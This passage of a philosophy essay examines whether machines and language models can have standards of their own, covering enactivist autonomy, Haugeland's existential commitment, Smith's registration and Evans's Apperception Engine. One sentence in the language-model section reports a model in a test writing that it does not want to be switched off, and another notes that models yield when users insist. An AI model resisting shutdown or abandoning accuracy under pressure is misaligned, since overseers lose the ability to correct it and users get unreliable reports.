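| Cell that water enters by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
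| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides its swimming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The person with the tremor is of course an agent in other things she does. The test applies to one interaction at a time.

According to Barandiaran and colleagues, being alive is enough to meet the conditions but isn't necessary. The processes that sustain one another could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits, and the definition doesn't exclude artefacts.

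### A robot that recharges itself

Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied the same ideas to engineering in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009). Since the late 1980s many researchers had given their programs robot bodies, hoping that contact with the world would make the programs' states mean something. Froese and Ziemke argued that this was not enough. Sensors and motors connect a robot with its surroundings, but what happens there still matters only to the people who built it. They argued that an artificial agent needs adaptivity and *constitutive autonomy*, which means that it produces and maintains itself as an individual. Engineers would have to create conditions in which an agent could form and keep itself going, rather than build the agent itself.

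A programmer sets a cleaning robot to drive to its dock whenever its charge drops below 20%. If she had chosen 2%, the robot would often stop in the middle of the floor, and if she had chosen 95%, it would hardly clean anything. Either setting would annoy the owner, but neither would be worse for the robot, because its casing, motors and memory don't need charge to go on existing. When it goes flat, someone carries it to the dock and it works as before.

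The definition given by Barandiaran and colleagues doesn't easily exclude this robot. Driving needs charge, docking needs driving, and charge needs docking, so each process keeps another going and would stop without the others. They exclude such cases mainly in a footnote, where they add that regulation has to come from the system as a whole. A component that applies a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system counts as an outside constraint. The 20% rule is such a constraint, even though it is stored inside the robot. They admit that the requirement is hard to spell out. It may also exclude more than they want, because some of a bacterium's receptors work in a fairly fixed way too.

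A robot can be built to recharge itself without a rule that compares its battery charge with a number. Around 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built small wheeled "tortoises" that were supposed to recharge themselves in a hutch with a bright lamp inside. A fully charged tortoise turned away from the lamp. As its battery ran down, its amplifier became less sensitive, so the lamp stopped repelling it and it could drive in. However, a tortoise remained intact even when its battery was flat.

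Now suppose that electromagnets hold the cleaning robot's wheels to its body and let go when the charge falls to 8%. The robot then falls apart, and nobody will reassemble it. If the programmer had set the robot to return to its dock at 5%, it would fall apart before it set off. That would be a new kind of mistake, because the standard it violates depends on how the robot holds together rather than on how clean she wants the floor.

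Making a machine easier to break, though, seems an odd way to give it standards of its own. If fragility were enough, adding a self-destruct switch would work too. Enactivists can answer that the robot still lacks both of Froese and Ziemke's requirements. It doesn't make its magnets or replace its wheels, so it only puts off its destruction, whereas a cell keeps rebuilding itself. It also can't correct its rule. If the magnets aged and began to let go at 25% charge, it would still wait for 20% before going to the dock. A robot that detected its wheels loosening and went to the dock earlier would be adaptive in a small way. If it also made its own replacement parts out of scrap, enactivists would have little reason to deny that a flat battery was bad for it, even though people had designed the first version.

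### Habits instead of metabolism

Building a robot that makes itself has proved difficult, so Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, take up Di Paolo's suggestion of building robots that acquire habits instead. Someone who smokes with her morning coffee strengthens the habit each time, and if she stops for long enough it fades. The habit depends on being repeated, much as a cell depends on its reactions. Enactivists call this kind of self-maintenance *sensorimotor autonomy*. It gives them an account of norms that don't come from survival, since running out of cigarettes is bad for the habit even though it is good for the smoker's lungs.

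Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran simulated a robot along these lines. Each time it moved a certain way in a given sensory situation, it became more likely to do so again, while tendencies it didn't use decayed. Some patterns of movement kept themselves going. Such a robot might develop a habit of circling a lamp and resume circling after somebody pushed it away.

This robot can fail to keep up its habit, so not everything it does counts as right. But if someone pushes it often enough, the old circle fades and a new path becomes the habit. The robot then has a different norm, and nothing in it makes the change a loss or an improvement. Wittgenstein's diarist had a similar problem, since his standard changed with whatever he did. A person with many habits has less of this problem, because a new habit may conflict with the rest. Smoking makes it harder to keep up running, for example, and she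 may give up one for the sake of the other.

### Whether a program could do it

Enactivists disagree about whether any of this could happen in a computer. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that it couldn't. They borrow a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage between small worlds, in which every problem is well defined, and large worlds, in which most are not. An algorithm operates in a small world, because someone has fixed in advance the symbols it can handle and what it can do with them. An organism lives in a large world, so before it can solve a problem it has to define the problem by picking out what is relevant in a vague situation. They call this *relevance realisation* and think every organism does it, including bacteria.

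Suppose smoke drifts across the floor the robot is cleaning. The robot has variables for light, distance and charge, so it can register the smoke only as a drop in the light reading. A person in the room smells burning and stops what she is doing. She could not have listed every such case beforehand, and checking everything she knows for relevance would take too long.

Jaeger and colleagues compare relevance with fitness in evolution. No feature of the world is relevant in every situation, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment. An organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it also shape one another, so none of them is fixed first. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can completely capture this process, although algorithms can simulate parts of it.

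The description of organisms is convincing, but the conclusion about algorithms doesn't obviously follow. Programs routinely compute quantities that depend on one another by starting with a guess and adjusting all of them until they fit together. Jaeger and colleagues would say that in life the list of quantities also changes. But a single bacterium has a limited set of receptors and can't detect anything that affects none of them, just as the robot can't smell smoke. If the bacterium still counts as living in a large world, this must be because its sensitivity serves its own survival. The argument then rests on self-production again, not on the limits of algorithms. An argument from those limits also wouldn't apply to artefacts that ran no program, such as Pask's cell.

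Georgeon and Riegler (2019), in *CASH only*, argue the opposite, that a computational entity can gain constitutive autonomy through what they call motorsensory self-programming. The entity tries actions, learns patterns in what follows, and stores these patterns as new programs, which it can rehearse internally or carry out. A robot might learn "push, feel resistance, turn" as one unit, then build longer routines from it. Over time, the world comes to appear different to the part that selects the robot's behaviour.

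Georgeon and Riegler use "constitutive autonomy" to mean a system's capacity to keep developing its own constitution and its coupling with the environment, whereas for Froese and Ziemke it involves a system maintaining itself when it could otherwise fall apart. A program that rewrites itself could have the first kind of autonomy without being in any danger. That autonomy would give it some control over its features and categories, but would not explain why any result was bad for it.

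Kiverstein and colleagues look for a middle way in *active inference*. This is a theory, due mainly to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which an agent acts to keep its sensations within the range it expects. "Expects" has a technical sense here. A fish is usually in water, so being on land is improbable for a fish. The theory measures the improbability of a sensory state s by its surprise:

surprise = −ln p(s)

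A state with probability 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprise of about 6.9. An organism can't calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. But it can calculate a quantity called free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise, so keeping free energy low keeps surprise low.

Two pendulums that hang from one beam and fall into step also fit this description, so minimising free energy can't be enough for agency. Kiverstein and colleagues call what the pendulums do "mere" active inference. In "adaptive" active inference, an agent compares possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. It has to balance getting preferred sensations against exploring, which may temporarily increase its uncertainty. Their example is a bacterium simulated by Alexander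 Tschantz and colleagues. It ran when it expected running to take it up a gradient, and tumbled when it estimated running was worth less.

The simulated bacterium can't starve, and Kiverstein and colleagues accept that it models sensorimotor autonomy rather than biological autonomy. Its preference for rising concentrations is therefore part of the model its programmers gave it, and false sugar would satisfy that preference completely. Most active inference models also start with a programmer's list of possible actions, so the programmer has already decided what is relevant.

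A similar difficulty arises with the cleaning robot. Its designer could make low charge improbable in its model, and the robot would then dock to avoid surprise, but this would be the 20% rule rewritten as a probability. If the robot instead learned its expectations from its own past, and had spent most of last year in a cupboard with a flat battery, it would expect a flat battery. Its expectations would reflect what usually happens to it, which may not be good for it.

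Some enactivists have also objected to the mathematics. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that a system which always returns to the same set of states soon loses all trace of its history, whereas organisms develop and change permanently. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues found that, in simple systems, the equations apply only if agent and environment affect each other symmetrically, which would rule out interactional asymmetry. Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the equations are idealisations, and that real agents can depart from them for a time while conforming to them on average. This reply may save active inference as a description of organisms, but it weakens the case for using it to build an agent, because a robot that runs the equations might have only the idealised properties, not the ones its builders wanted. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that most of the formal work remains to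 be done.

### Language models

Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied the three conditions to language models in 2024. They concluded that a model is not an individual in the required sense, because its own activity doesn't produce it and hardly affects it. A chat doesn't change the network's weights, for example. They also concluded that a model doesn't generate its own norms, and that it partly fails the asymmetry condition because it doesn't start or sustain its exchanges. They described ChatGPT as a library that talks. In the same year, Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann argued that people who use language have bodies, take part in joint activities and have something at stake, and that none of this is true of language models.

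The point about asymmetry has become weaker, since developers now run models as agents that work for hours on a task and decide when to search, write or stop. The other two points have held up better. A company that shuts down a model can keep its weights on a disk and start it again years later, unchanged. If a model in a test writes that it doesn't want to be switched off, this may matter a great deal for safety, but on the enactive account the model had no decaying parts that the sentence could have helped to preserve. A company may also retire a model that loses customers. That resembles selection, which can give the model's parts functions, but the model still doesn't have to maintain its own existence.

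### Survival and truth

Even if survival gives an organism standards of its own, they may not be standards of accuracy. Suppose a rabbit hears a rustle that comes from a fox 2% of the time. The rabbit loses 1 unit of energy by running away and 100 by staying when there is a fox. On average it loses 0.02 × 100 = 2 units by staying, so it should run every time. If its alarm means "fox", the alarm is false 98 times out of 100, yet the rabbit is better off for it. Likewise, the robot with magnetic wheels would last longer if its gauge always showed 10% less charge than it had, even though every reading would be wrong.

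An enactivist might say that the alarm means only "worth running from", and so is right every time. This fits the bacterium well, but it avoids the problem by giving up truth as the standard. A person can believe there is a fox in the hedge, discover there isn't, and count herself wrong even though running did her no harm. She can also be wrong about things that don't affect her survival, such as how many moons Jupiter has.

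The best enactive answer is that survival supplies only the first norms, and others build on them. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces such a path from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. Movement is an early step. Barandiaran and colleagues take up the mathematician Henri Poincaré's 1895 suggestion that we get our idea of space from what we can do and undo. If a cup slides across someone's field of view because she turned her head, she can bring it back by turning the other way, but this won't restore the view if the cup itself moved. An animal that can do this can separate changes in itself from changes in things, and can keep track of an object that stays the same as the animal moves around it. The bacterium can do neither, because it can't tell that it has moved.

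An expectation about objects of this kind can be wrong without threatening anyone's life. Someone who reaches round a cup for the handle and finds it has none has made a mistake about the cup, and her action no longer runs smoothly. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that further norms can come from society, as long as the individual takes them on, can fail at them, and is affected by the failure. An astronomer who announces a moon of Jupiter that doesn't exist may lose her standing as an astronomer. She doesn't die, but she has to maintain that standing, and in this case whether she keeps it depends on what is true of Jupiter.

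This explains how a creature could come to care about more than staying alive, but not yet why truth should take priority when it conflicts with keeping a practice going. Astrologers also have reputations to lose, and for centuries they have corrected one another's mistakes, such as putting Mars in the wrong sign. Such mistakes threaten the practice, but the fact that Mars has no influence on anyone's marriage doesn't, as long as clients keep coming. For truth to be their standard, astrologers would have to be prepared to give up astrology if they found that the planets don't influence people's lives. The need to keep a way of life going can't by itself give them a reason to do that.

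## Holding oneself to standards and to objects: Haugeland and Smith

In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), John Haugeland argued that people can be right or wrong about things because they insist that the things meet certain standards and would drop the whole practice if the things kept failing. He thought all knowledge of objects depends on this kind of commitment. An astrologer has it if they would give up astrology should the planets turn out to have no influence on people's lives. On his account, the standards that settle what counts as an object also make it possible to be mistaken about one.

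### Constitutive standards

A *constitutive standard* is a standard that things must meet to count as objects of a given domain. In chess, for example, a bishop must move only along diagonals. A bottle cap can serve as a bishop if the players move it that way, but a piece carved to look like a bishop doesn't count as one if they push it around at random.

Haugeland thought that playing chess takes two sorts of skill. *Mundane skills* let a player recognise and handle things in the game, such as telling a bishop from a pawn. *Constitutive skills* let a player tell whether what they have recognised meets the game's standards. The two depend on each other, because players must be able to recognise a bishop to check how it moved, and there would be no bishops if nobody applied the standards.

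The philosopher Henry Jackman explains in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* how this helps with the disjunction problem, which arose over the frog and the pellet. Suppose a walker sees a deer across a valley, but when she gets closer she sees a cow. The two sightings conflict only if she believes that deer don't turn into cows, since by "deer" she might mean "deer or distant cow". If she does believe this, and a dozen closer looks all show a cow, they "gang up on" the one sighting of a deer, as Haugeland put it. The frog has no equivalent of her belief about deer, so nothing it senses later can show it that it snapped at the wrong thing.

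### An impossible bishop

Suppose a chess player sees her opponent's bishop on a light square, although her record of the game has it on dark squares at every earlier move. She could recognise a bishop on any of the 64 squares, but this one can legally reach only 32 of them. Haugeland used the term *excluded zone* for what players could recognise but the standards rule out. If she could not recognise a bishop on the wrong colour, nothing she saw could conflict with the rule that a bishop stays on squares of one colour.

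She looks again, in case a shadow made a dark square look light. If the bishop still seems to be on a light square, she may doubt whether she can tell the pieces apart. The set is new to her, so she picks up a few pieces and may find that she has been mixing up bishops and pawns. If her eyesight and memory are both fine, then somebody has knocked the table or moved the piece illegally. For Haugeland, an illegal move is not, strictly speaking, a chess move, and the players put the bishop back.

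But suppose they are playing on the deck of a ship in heavy weather, and the pieces slide with every wave. Looking harder or putting the pieces back doesn't help. Eventually the players have to accept that these things can't be chess pieces here, and give up the game.

At the start, she could more easily have decided that bishops may change colour after all. If she did this whenever she saw something odd, though, no sighting could count against any other, and she could never misidentify a bishop. Haugeland said that testing is a farce if people revise their skills at the first sign of trouble. Never giving up would be just as bad, because a player who can explain away any position isn't testing anything either.

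*Existential commitment* is an attitude that avoids both failings. Someone who has it insists that things meet the standards, works to find out what went wrong when they seem not to, and is prepared to give up the practice if she can't fix the problem. The commitment is "existential" because she also risks part of who she is, such as being a chess player or a physicist.

### Results that a theory rules out

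Astronomers can't put a planet back in the right place, as chess players can with a bishop. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, Haugeland described science as a combination of skilled experiments and theoretical laws. The experiments could produce many results, and only some of them are compatible with the laws. Scientists therefore put their claims at risk, which he thought astrologers don't do.

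In 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy timed neutrinos sent from CERN, about 730 km away. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have, which relativity rules out. Like the chess player, the physicists first looked again, repeating the measurement and getting the same result. They then checked their way of looking and, early the next year, found a badly connected fibre-optic cable in their equipment.

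Newton's theory of gravity did not survive a similar conflict. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit rotates about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly an eightieth of a degree, faster than the theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier had explained irregularities in the motion of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. He proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever confirmed it. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his own theory of gravity accounted for the extra rotation without another planet.

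Haugeland would see two kinds of responsibility in this case. Ordinary responsibility is caring whether theory and observation agree, and it kept astronomers looking for the planet. A deeper responsibility is facing the possibility that the whole theory must be given up. He thought distinctively human intentionality depends on this deeper responsibility too, "at least sometimes and in some people".

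Haugeland thought that any account of objectivity must allow for everyone being consistently wrong, so he rejected theories that base correctness on agreement in a community. Agreement can settle what counts as a greeting. If everyone in a town starts greeting people by touching elbows, then touching elbows is a greeting there, and the whole town can't be mistaken about it. But every astronomer who trusted Newton's theory was wrong about how Mercury would move, and their own measurements and calculations showed it. Physicists chose their laws, and so chose which results to treat as impossible, but they did not choose where Mercury would be, so they could be wrong by standards they had set themselves.

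### What Haugeland thought machines lack

When two bolts cling together, the camera registers two outlines and the coil registers one pulse, but nothing in the sorting machine makes these readings incompatible. The engineers could add a rule that the counts must match and a routine that sends the parts past again when the counts differ. The machine would then check again, much as the chess player does, but only as long as the engineers left the rule in place.

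Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was cautious about the future, adding that machines lack personality "at present" (quoted in Lemelin 2025, *Haugeland's understanding*). By 2006 he had become "quite confident" that computational machines are incapable of taking responsibility for what they value and do. He argued that a person can refuse to follow a rule, whereas a computer can't refuse to run its highest-priority program. He rejected as absurd and even vile the idea that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is only following a higher-priority rule of her own.

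Haugeland is more confident in his argument than he should be. A brain cell can't refuse to fire when its inputs are strong enough, yet people can refuse things. If refusing is something a whole person does, a whole computer system might also be able to refuse, even though its processor can't. Haugeland makes this point about parts and wholes against Searle earlier in the same interview, when he says that nobody expected the processor to understand Chinese, only the system it belongs to. His conclusion also covers only computational machines, not all artefacts.

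### Registration

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist strongly influenced by Haugeland, asked in *On the Origin of Objects* (1996) what must be true of a system for it to take an object to be an object. He used the term *registration* for taking the world to consist of particular objects, properties and relations. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, his friend for over 30 years, quotes his view that intelligence achieves registration and can't simply start from it.

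Smith compared registration to deciding how many islands there are in a group. As Lucy Keer relates in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), the answer depends on how much detail one includes, because there may be no definite point at which an outcrop of rock becomes an island. Smith thought this was because the world has far more detail than any division into objects can capture, not merely because the word "island" is vague. A ferry company and a team surveying seabirds might count the islands differently, but either can still be wrong about the coast.

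Programmers gave early AI programs symbols for ready-made objects. Elliott Hauser, reviewing *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that in Smith's terms these programs only registered human registrations. Such a program might recommend boiling an infected kidney because it had no information about what that would do to the patient. Neural networks work from masses of low-level data, such as pixels, and find their own patterns. Smith considered this a real advance but thought that much of the detail is lost when the network's output is a single label or a credit score.

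One of Smith's examples concerns an object's identity over time. Someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, and just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. He objects that the computer can't distinguish "whatever is in the slot" from the particular stick that was there.

A programmer could make the computer check the stick's serial number, but "the stick with this number" is only another description, and a better trickster could copy the number too. The copy might also fool the stick's owner. But if she later finds her own stick in the trickster's pocket, she will think the file went to the wrong place, even though the other stick passed every check. The computer treats any stick that passes every check as the right one.

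Smith thought that representation exists for cases like the stick in the pocket. No signal from the stick reaches its owner, but she can still think about it and act on that thought, for instance by asking for it back. He argued that giving a machine sensors would not be enough, because the machine would also have to keep track of things it isn't in contact with. He added that people do this through a vast network of social practices.

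### Reckoning and judgement

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith called what computers do *reckoning*. A reckoning system manipulates representations, often brilliantly, without understanding what they are about. He used *judgement* to mean deliberation that is fair, open-minded, and grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. A system with judgement can distinguish appearance from reality, and it defers to the world when its registration of something doesn't fit the world. The difference between right and wrong must also matter to it.

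A program could assign a 97% chance that a photograph shows a bolt, and be right in 97% of such cases, without distinguishing the bolt from the photograph. Smith thought that making this distinction also requires a sense of oneself as a knower. To think "it looked like my stick, but it wasn't", a person needs some idea of how things looked to her, as opposed to how they were.

Smith agreed with Haugeland that nothing matters to present computers. He wrote that neither deep learning nor any proposal for its successor would lead to genuine intelligence. According to Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, he thought more data or computing power could not turn reckoning into judgement. But he did not think computers would always be this way, and expected that people would soon have to learn to live with "synthetic intelligent creatures", designed at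 first by people and later by the creatures themselves.

Mitchell thinks Smith's verdict on existing approaches was still true in 2026. She argues that language models are given a world that human writers have already divided into things. This fairly describes where a model's categories come from, but children also learn many of their categories from other people's talk. On Smith's account, what matters is whether the learner can later find that a category doesn't fit the things it is supposed to cover, and change it for that reason.

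### Are the standards only conventions?

Jackman accepts that people need both of Haugeland's kinds of skill to be right or wrong about objects. But he objects that, on Haugeland's account, the constitutive standards themselves can never be wrong. Haugeland wrote that repairing one's constitutive skills changes the game, so a standard can turn out to be unworkable but can't be false. Jackman compares this with Henri Poincaré's view that the axioms of geometry define terms such as "point" and "line".

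Jackman borrows a case from Hilary Putnam in which we discover that all cats have always been robots. We would naturally say that we had been wrong to think cats were animals, but Haugeland seems to have to say that there never were any cats. Similarly, when botanists found that lilies are not a natural kind, they did not conclude that there were no lilies. On Haugeland's view, if Aristotle's physics was unworkable, its followers would have spent their lives talking about nothing.

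Haugeland did allow that standards can be repaired, and he thought repairing them was often the main task in science. In a later essay that Lemelin quotes, he wrote that a discipline can change so radically that "it makes as much sense" to say it died and another replaced it. This suggests he didn't think much depended on which description we choose. But the history of Mercury supports Jackman. Astronomers gave up Newton's law but kept believing in the planet, and they naturally said they had been wrong about it all along.

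Even so, Haugeland's standards differ from ordinary conventions such as driving on the left, which works wherever people agree to do it. Astronomers could not have made Newton's law of gravitation fit Mercury's orbit by agreeing that it did.

The disagreement affects how much a machine would have to be able to do. On Haugeland's account, it would have to be able to abandon a whole practice. On Jackman's preferred alternative, general beliefs and particular findings correct one another, so a machine could begin by revising one belief at a time, as people did with lilies. It still couldn't revise a belief whenever that was convenient, or it would be like the player who lets bishops change colour.

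Jackman also objects to Haugeland's view of belief. If rationality is a constitutive standard for beliefs, as legal movement is for chess pieces, then strictly speaking nobody can have irrational beliefs. Yet almost everybody has some beliefs that contradict each other. By the same reasoning, the fact that a language model contradicts itself is not enough to show that it has no beliefs.

### An ideal that few people meet

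Smith also used "judgement" in its everyday sense, for what someone lacks when she doesn't think about the consequences of her actions, and compared it to practical wisdom. Keer found this hard to combine with the USB stick. She couldn't tell whether he was describing a specific mechanism or a broad vision with the theory still to come. Hauser asks what Smith would say about people who lack judgement, since racism and sexism existed in people long before they existed in algorithms. If most people often lack judgement, its absence doesn't distinguish machines from us.

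Smith could reply that he expected people to fall short, since he called judgement the standard to which human thinking should aspire. But he seems to have combined two requirements that differ greatly in difficulty. A foreman who hires only his cousins has poor judgement, yet if he posts a contract to the wrong cousin, he knows he has made a mistake about a particular man and can correct it. Most adults meet this easier requirement every day, and it is the one that matters for having objects at all. Treating it as part of wisdom makes the difference between people and machines look greater than it is.

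Haugeland's requirement that some people sometimes take the deeper responsibility is easier to meet, but it raises a different problem. Suppose a laboratory technician never questions the theory behind his measurements. The measurements are still about neutrinos, presumably because he works with physicists who would question the theory if necessary. A language model that analysed the same data could work with the same physicists. Haugeland could answer that the technician is capable of taking responsibility, even if he never does, and that the model isn't. He would then need evidence that the model lacks this capacity, beyond the fact that it has never used it.

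Hauser also points out that algorithms now produce part of the reality that a system with judgement is supposed to defer to. A woman with a credit score of 550 really has that score, and banks treat her accordingly. The score can still be wrong about whether she would repay a loan, but a bank's refusal to lend to her might cause her to miss the payments that the score predicted she would miss.

### Feeling or conduct

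Both accounts require that something matter to the system, but it is unclear whether the system must therefore have feelings. The writer David Chapman, commenting on Keer's essay, guessed that Smith's main observation was that nobody clearly understands what it would be to actually care about the world. Smith refused to treat commitment as a matter of emotion rather than reason, and wrote of a "dispassionate passion". Bennett Helm has argued that Haugeland's theory of truth is incomplete without emotional caring.

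Haugeland mostly described commitment as a way of acting. He called it an insistent way of responding and playing, so someone may count as committed if they keep looking for what went wrong and don't settle for a convenient answer. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which builds on his work and that of Wilfrid Sellars, likewise requires resilience for genuine rule-following.

Suppose a bookkeeper finds at the end of a long day that her accounts are out by 3p. She is bored and has no feelings about the 3p, but she goes back through the invoices until she finds the error. Her colleague is upset by the same discrepancy and invents an entry for 3p so that he can go home. Of the two, only she is committed to getting the accounts right.

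Accounting software can refuse to close the month until the totals match, even more strictly than a bookkeeper would. This falls short of commitment because the software checks only the totals, not the transactions they are supposed to record. It accepts an invented entry as readily as a real one, and it never checks whether the goods on an invoice arrived. A machine that also refused to close the month until its entries matched the actual transactions would be much harder to dismiss. Someone could still say that it was only going through the motions, but they would have to explain what a feeling would add to its ability to be wrong about a 3p discrepancy.

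### Language models

Lemelin applies Haugeland's ideas to language models in an article in *Continental Philosophy Review*. He starts from a 1979 essay in which Haugeland distinguished four kinds of holism, meaning ways in which understanding a piece of language or behaviour depends on something larger.

| Kind of holism | What understanding depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional interpretation | How the piece fits with the rest of the behaviour | An output counts as a queen move only given the earlier moves |
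| Common-sense | Background knowledge that nobody states | "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" |
| Situation | The whole situation, including what may happen next | A clue in a detective story |
| Existential | A reader who cares who she is over her life as a whole | Caring about guilt, folly or self-respect |

Lemelin accepts that language models seem to meet all of these conditions except the existential one. ChatGPT, for instance, said that "it" referred to the raincoat, and explained that the bathtub being wet would give no clear reason to leave a coat there. Researchers who used such ambiguous sentences to test machines for common sense, in the Winograd Schema Challenge, have conceded that language models beat the test.

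Lemelin nevertheless denies that the models understand anything. He adapts a distinction from the philosopher Matthew Boyle, who argued that reason makes human perception different in kind from that of other animals. On an *additive* theory, people and language models share an ability to process text, and people have something extra, such as a sense of self. Lemelin defends a *transformative* theory, on which caring changes all the other abilities. He rejects the common reply that models could understand without caring, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. He thinks that without caring, what the model does with a text isn't the same activity as reading.

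Lemelin gives the example of a biologist studying cell division. She has to pay attention both to what she sees and to her discipline's norms about what is possible, and her goals and her view of herself depend on getting it right. She must also be ready to find that the norms need revising. Following Haugeland's reading of Martin Heidegger, Lemelin connects this with a non-biological kind of death, in which a way of living stops making sense and the person loses the identity she had in it. He argues that language models have no such life to lose, so there are no entities for them to be right or wrong about.

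This explains what models would be missing if they didn't care, but it gives little evidence that they don't. Lemelin cites their indifference to the stakes of what they write, and refers to a lawsuit in which a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. Such indifference can have terrible results, but a callous person can still understand every word he says. Lemelin also acknowledges that a model's outputs are often indistinguishable from a person's. If the difference never shows in what a model does, it is hard to see what could count for or against his view.

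Haugeland's theory may not require a transformative view. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, uses the theory to explain how human rationality develops in steps from abilities that infants and other animals share, beginning with representation and ending with metacognition, or thinking about one's own thoughts. Temple writes about people and animals, but if they could reach Haugeland's kind of objectivity gradually, a machine might too. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023) starts from Heidegger and Haugeland and concludes that people might eventually make computers give a damn.

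### Evidence of commitment

Neither Haugeland nor Smith proposed a test for machines, but their accounts suggest what to look for. Suppose the bolt factory has a language model reconcile its daily counts. The coil registers 5,000 parts going in, but the boxes contain 5,012. The model could change one figure to match the other, or report both without investigating. If it were committed to the existence of definite parts, it would treat the result as impossible, since bolts don't appear from nowhere. It might recount the boxes, then run 100 hand-counted parts past the coil and discover that two parts stuck together produce only one pulse.

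This would be stronger evidence if the delay lowered the model's score, or if the model refused a manager's instruction to write down 5,000. Language models often give in when a user insists, which so far is evidence against their holding themselves to standards.

Now suppose the factory installs a cutter that divides some of the parts on the belt. The counts stop matching, and no check finds a fault. The model found the clinging bolts earlier only because it didn't drop its rule about parts at the first mismatch. But if it never drops the rule, it will keep attributing the mismatches to the coil. The best evidence of existential commitment would be that, after running out of other explanations, it gives up counting and proposes comparing total weights instead. It should also correct its earlier reports that wrongly identified the coil as the cause.

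Developers could train a model to do each of these things, so passing the tests might show only that it had learned what scores well. But people also learn honesty partly through praise and punishment, and we judge them by what they do when honesty no longer benefits them. The most useful tests of a model would therefore set its score against its standards in a way its training didn't cover. No number of tests could rule out a quus-like commitment that lapses in the next case, but the same is true of a new accountant, and a firm still learns to trust her by watching how she deals with discrepancies.

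If the accountant falsified the books, the firm can ask her years later to explain herself. If a model writes a false report, it is less clear who or what would have to answer for it. The conversation in which the model wrote the report has ended, thousands of other copies had no part in it, and the company may have replaced the network since. A later copy could read the report and correct it, but to take responsibility in Haugeland's sense, it would have to treat the false report as its own mistake, and not just as an error in a document someone had given it.

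## Richard Evans's program that makes its own rules and objects

Richard Evans, a computer scientist who did his research at Imperial College London and DeepMind, thinks a machine could represent a world without getting its meanings from anyone else, but it would have to make its own rules for interpreting its sensors. Evans took this idea from Kant and wrote a program, the Apperception Engine, to try it out. "Apperception" is Kant's word for a mind's awareness of its thoughts as its own.

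### Counting one thing as another

People can do some things only by doing something else. A bride accepts her marriage vows by saying "I do", and a chess player moves her knight by pushing a piece of wood. Philosophers often describe this with the formula "x counts as y in context c". In an article for the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), Evans objected that the formula leaves out whoever does the counting. His version is:

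agent a counts x as y in context c

The shorter formula is harmless while everyone counts in the same way. But Wittgenstein imagined a person who naturally responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist. For that person, the gesture counts as pointing in the opposite direction.

Evans uses this idea to separate original from derived intentionality. A barometer's intentionality is derived because we, not the barometer, count the rise of its mercury as a sign of higher pressure. A system would have original intentionality if it counted its own sensor readings as representing a world outside it.

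This would explain little if counting were an act of thought that nobody could analyse, so Evans explains counting as making and applying rules. Some, which he calls rules of composition, give permission. An agent that counts some readings as an ear and others as a nose may count them all together as a face. Rules of connection impose obligations. Whatever the agent counts as a nose, it must also count as part of a face and must not count as an ear. In the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, rules of composition permit an agent to see the lines on the left as a mouth or as a pair of ears, but a rule of connection forbids it to see them as both.

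Evans argues that if an agent grouped its readings without rules, nothing would make them all parts of one agent's experience. The readings keep changing, but the constraints on the agent's rules stay the same. He concludes that any machine that builds rules within the right constraints, and uses them to interpret its readings, has original intentionality, whatever it is made of.

Searle would object that Evans's machine is still only running a program. Evans's argument therefore works only if making and applying such rules really is a way of counting, not just something we treat as counting.

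### From readings to a theory

Evans (2020), in *Kant’s Cognitive Architecture*, describes how the engine works:

1. It receives a sequence of sensor readings, with no labels to tell it what they are readings of.
2. It tries out a vocabulary, which consists of a number of objects and some properties and relations they might have.
3. Using this vocabulary, it searches for a theory. A theory describes how things were at the start, how they change, and which combinations are impossible.
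4. It runs the theory forward from the start and checks that the results include every reading. The theory may also contain objects and properties that no sensor detected.
5. It rejects any theory that fails one of four unity conditions.
6. It scores the theories that are left, keeps the best, and goes on to try larger vocabularies.

The unity conditions are Evans's version of what Kant thought a mind must do to experience a single world:

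- *Object connectedness*: at every moment, a chain of relations must link each object to every other. If no relation connected two lights, the theory would describe two separate worlds.
- *Conceptual unity*: every property or relation must exclude some alternative. For example, "on" might exclude "off".
- *Static unity*: the objects and properties present at any one moment must obey the theory's constraints, so no light can be both on and off.
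- *Temporal unity*: the theory's causal rules must connect each moment with the next. Anything the rules don't change stays as it was.

In *The Apperception Engine*, Evans (2022) argues that prediction is only part of making sense of sensory input. An agent must also interpret its readings as coming from objects that persist and whose attributes change according to general laws. A program can predict its readings without doing this. For example, it might learn that a 1 usually follows two 0s without representing any object, such as a light, that produces those readings.

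### Two flashing lights

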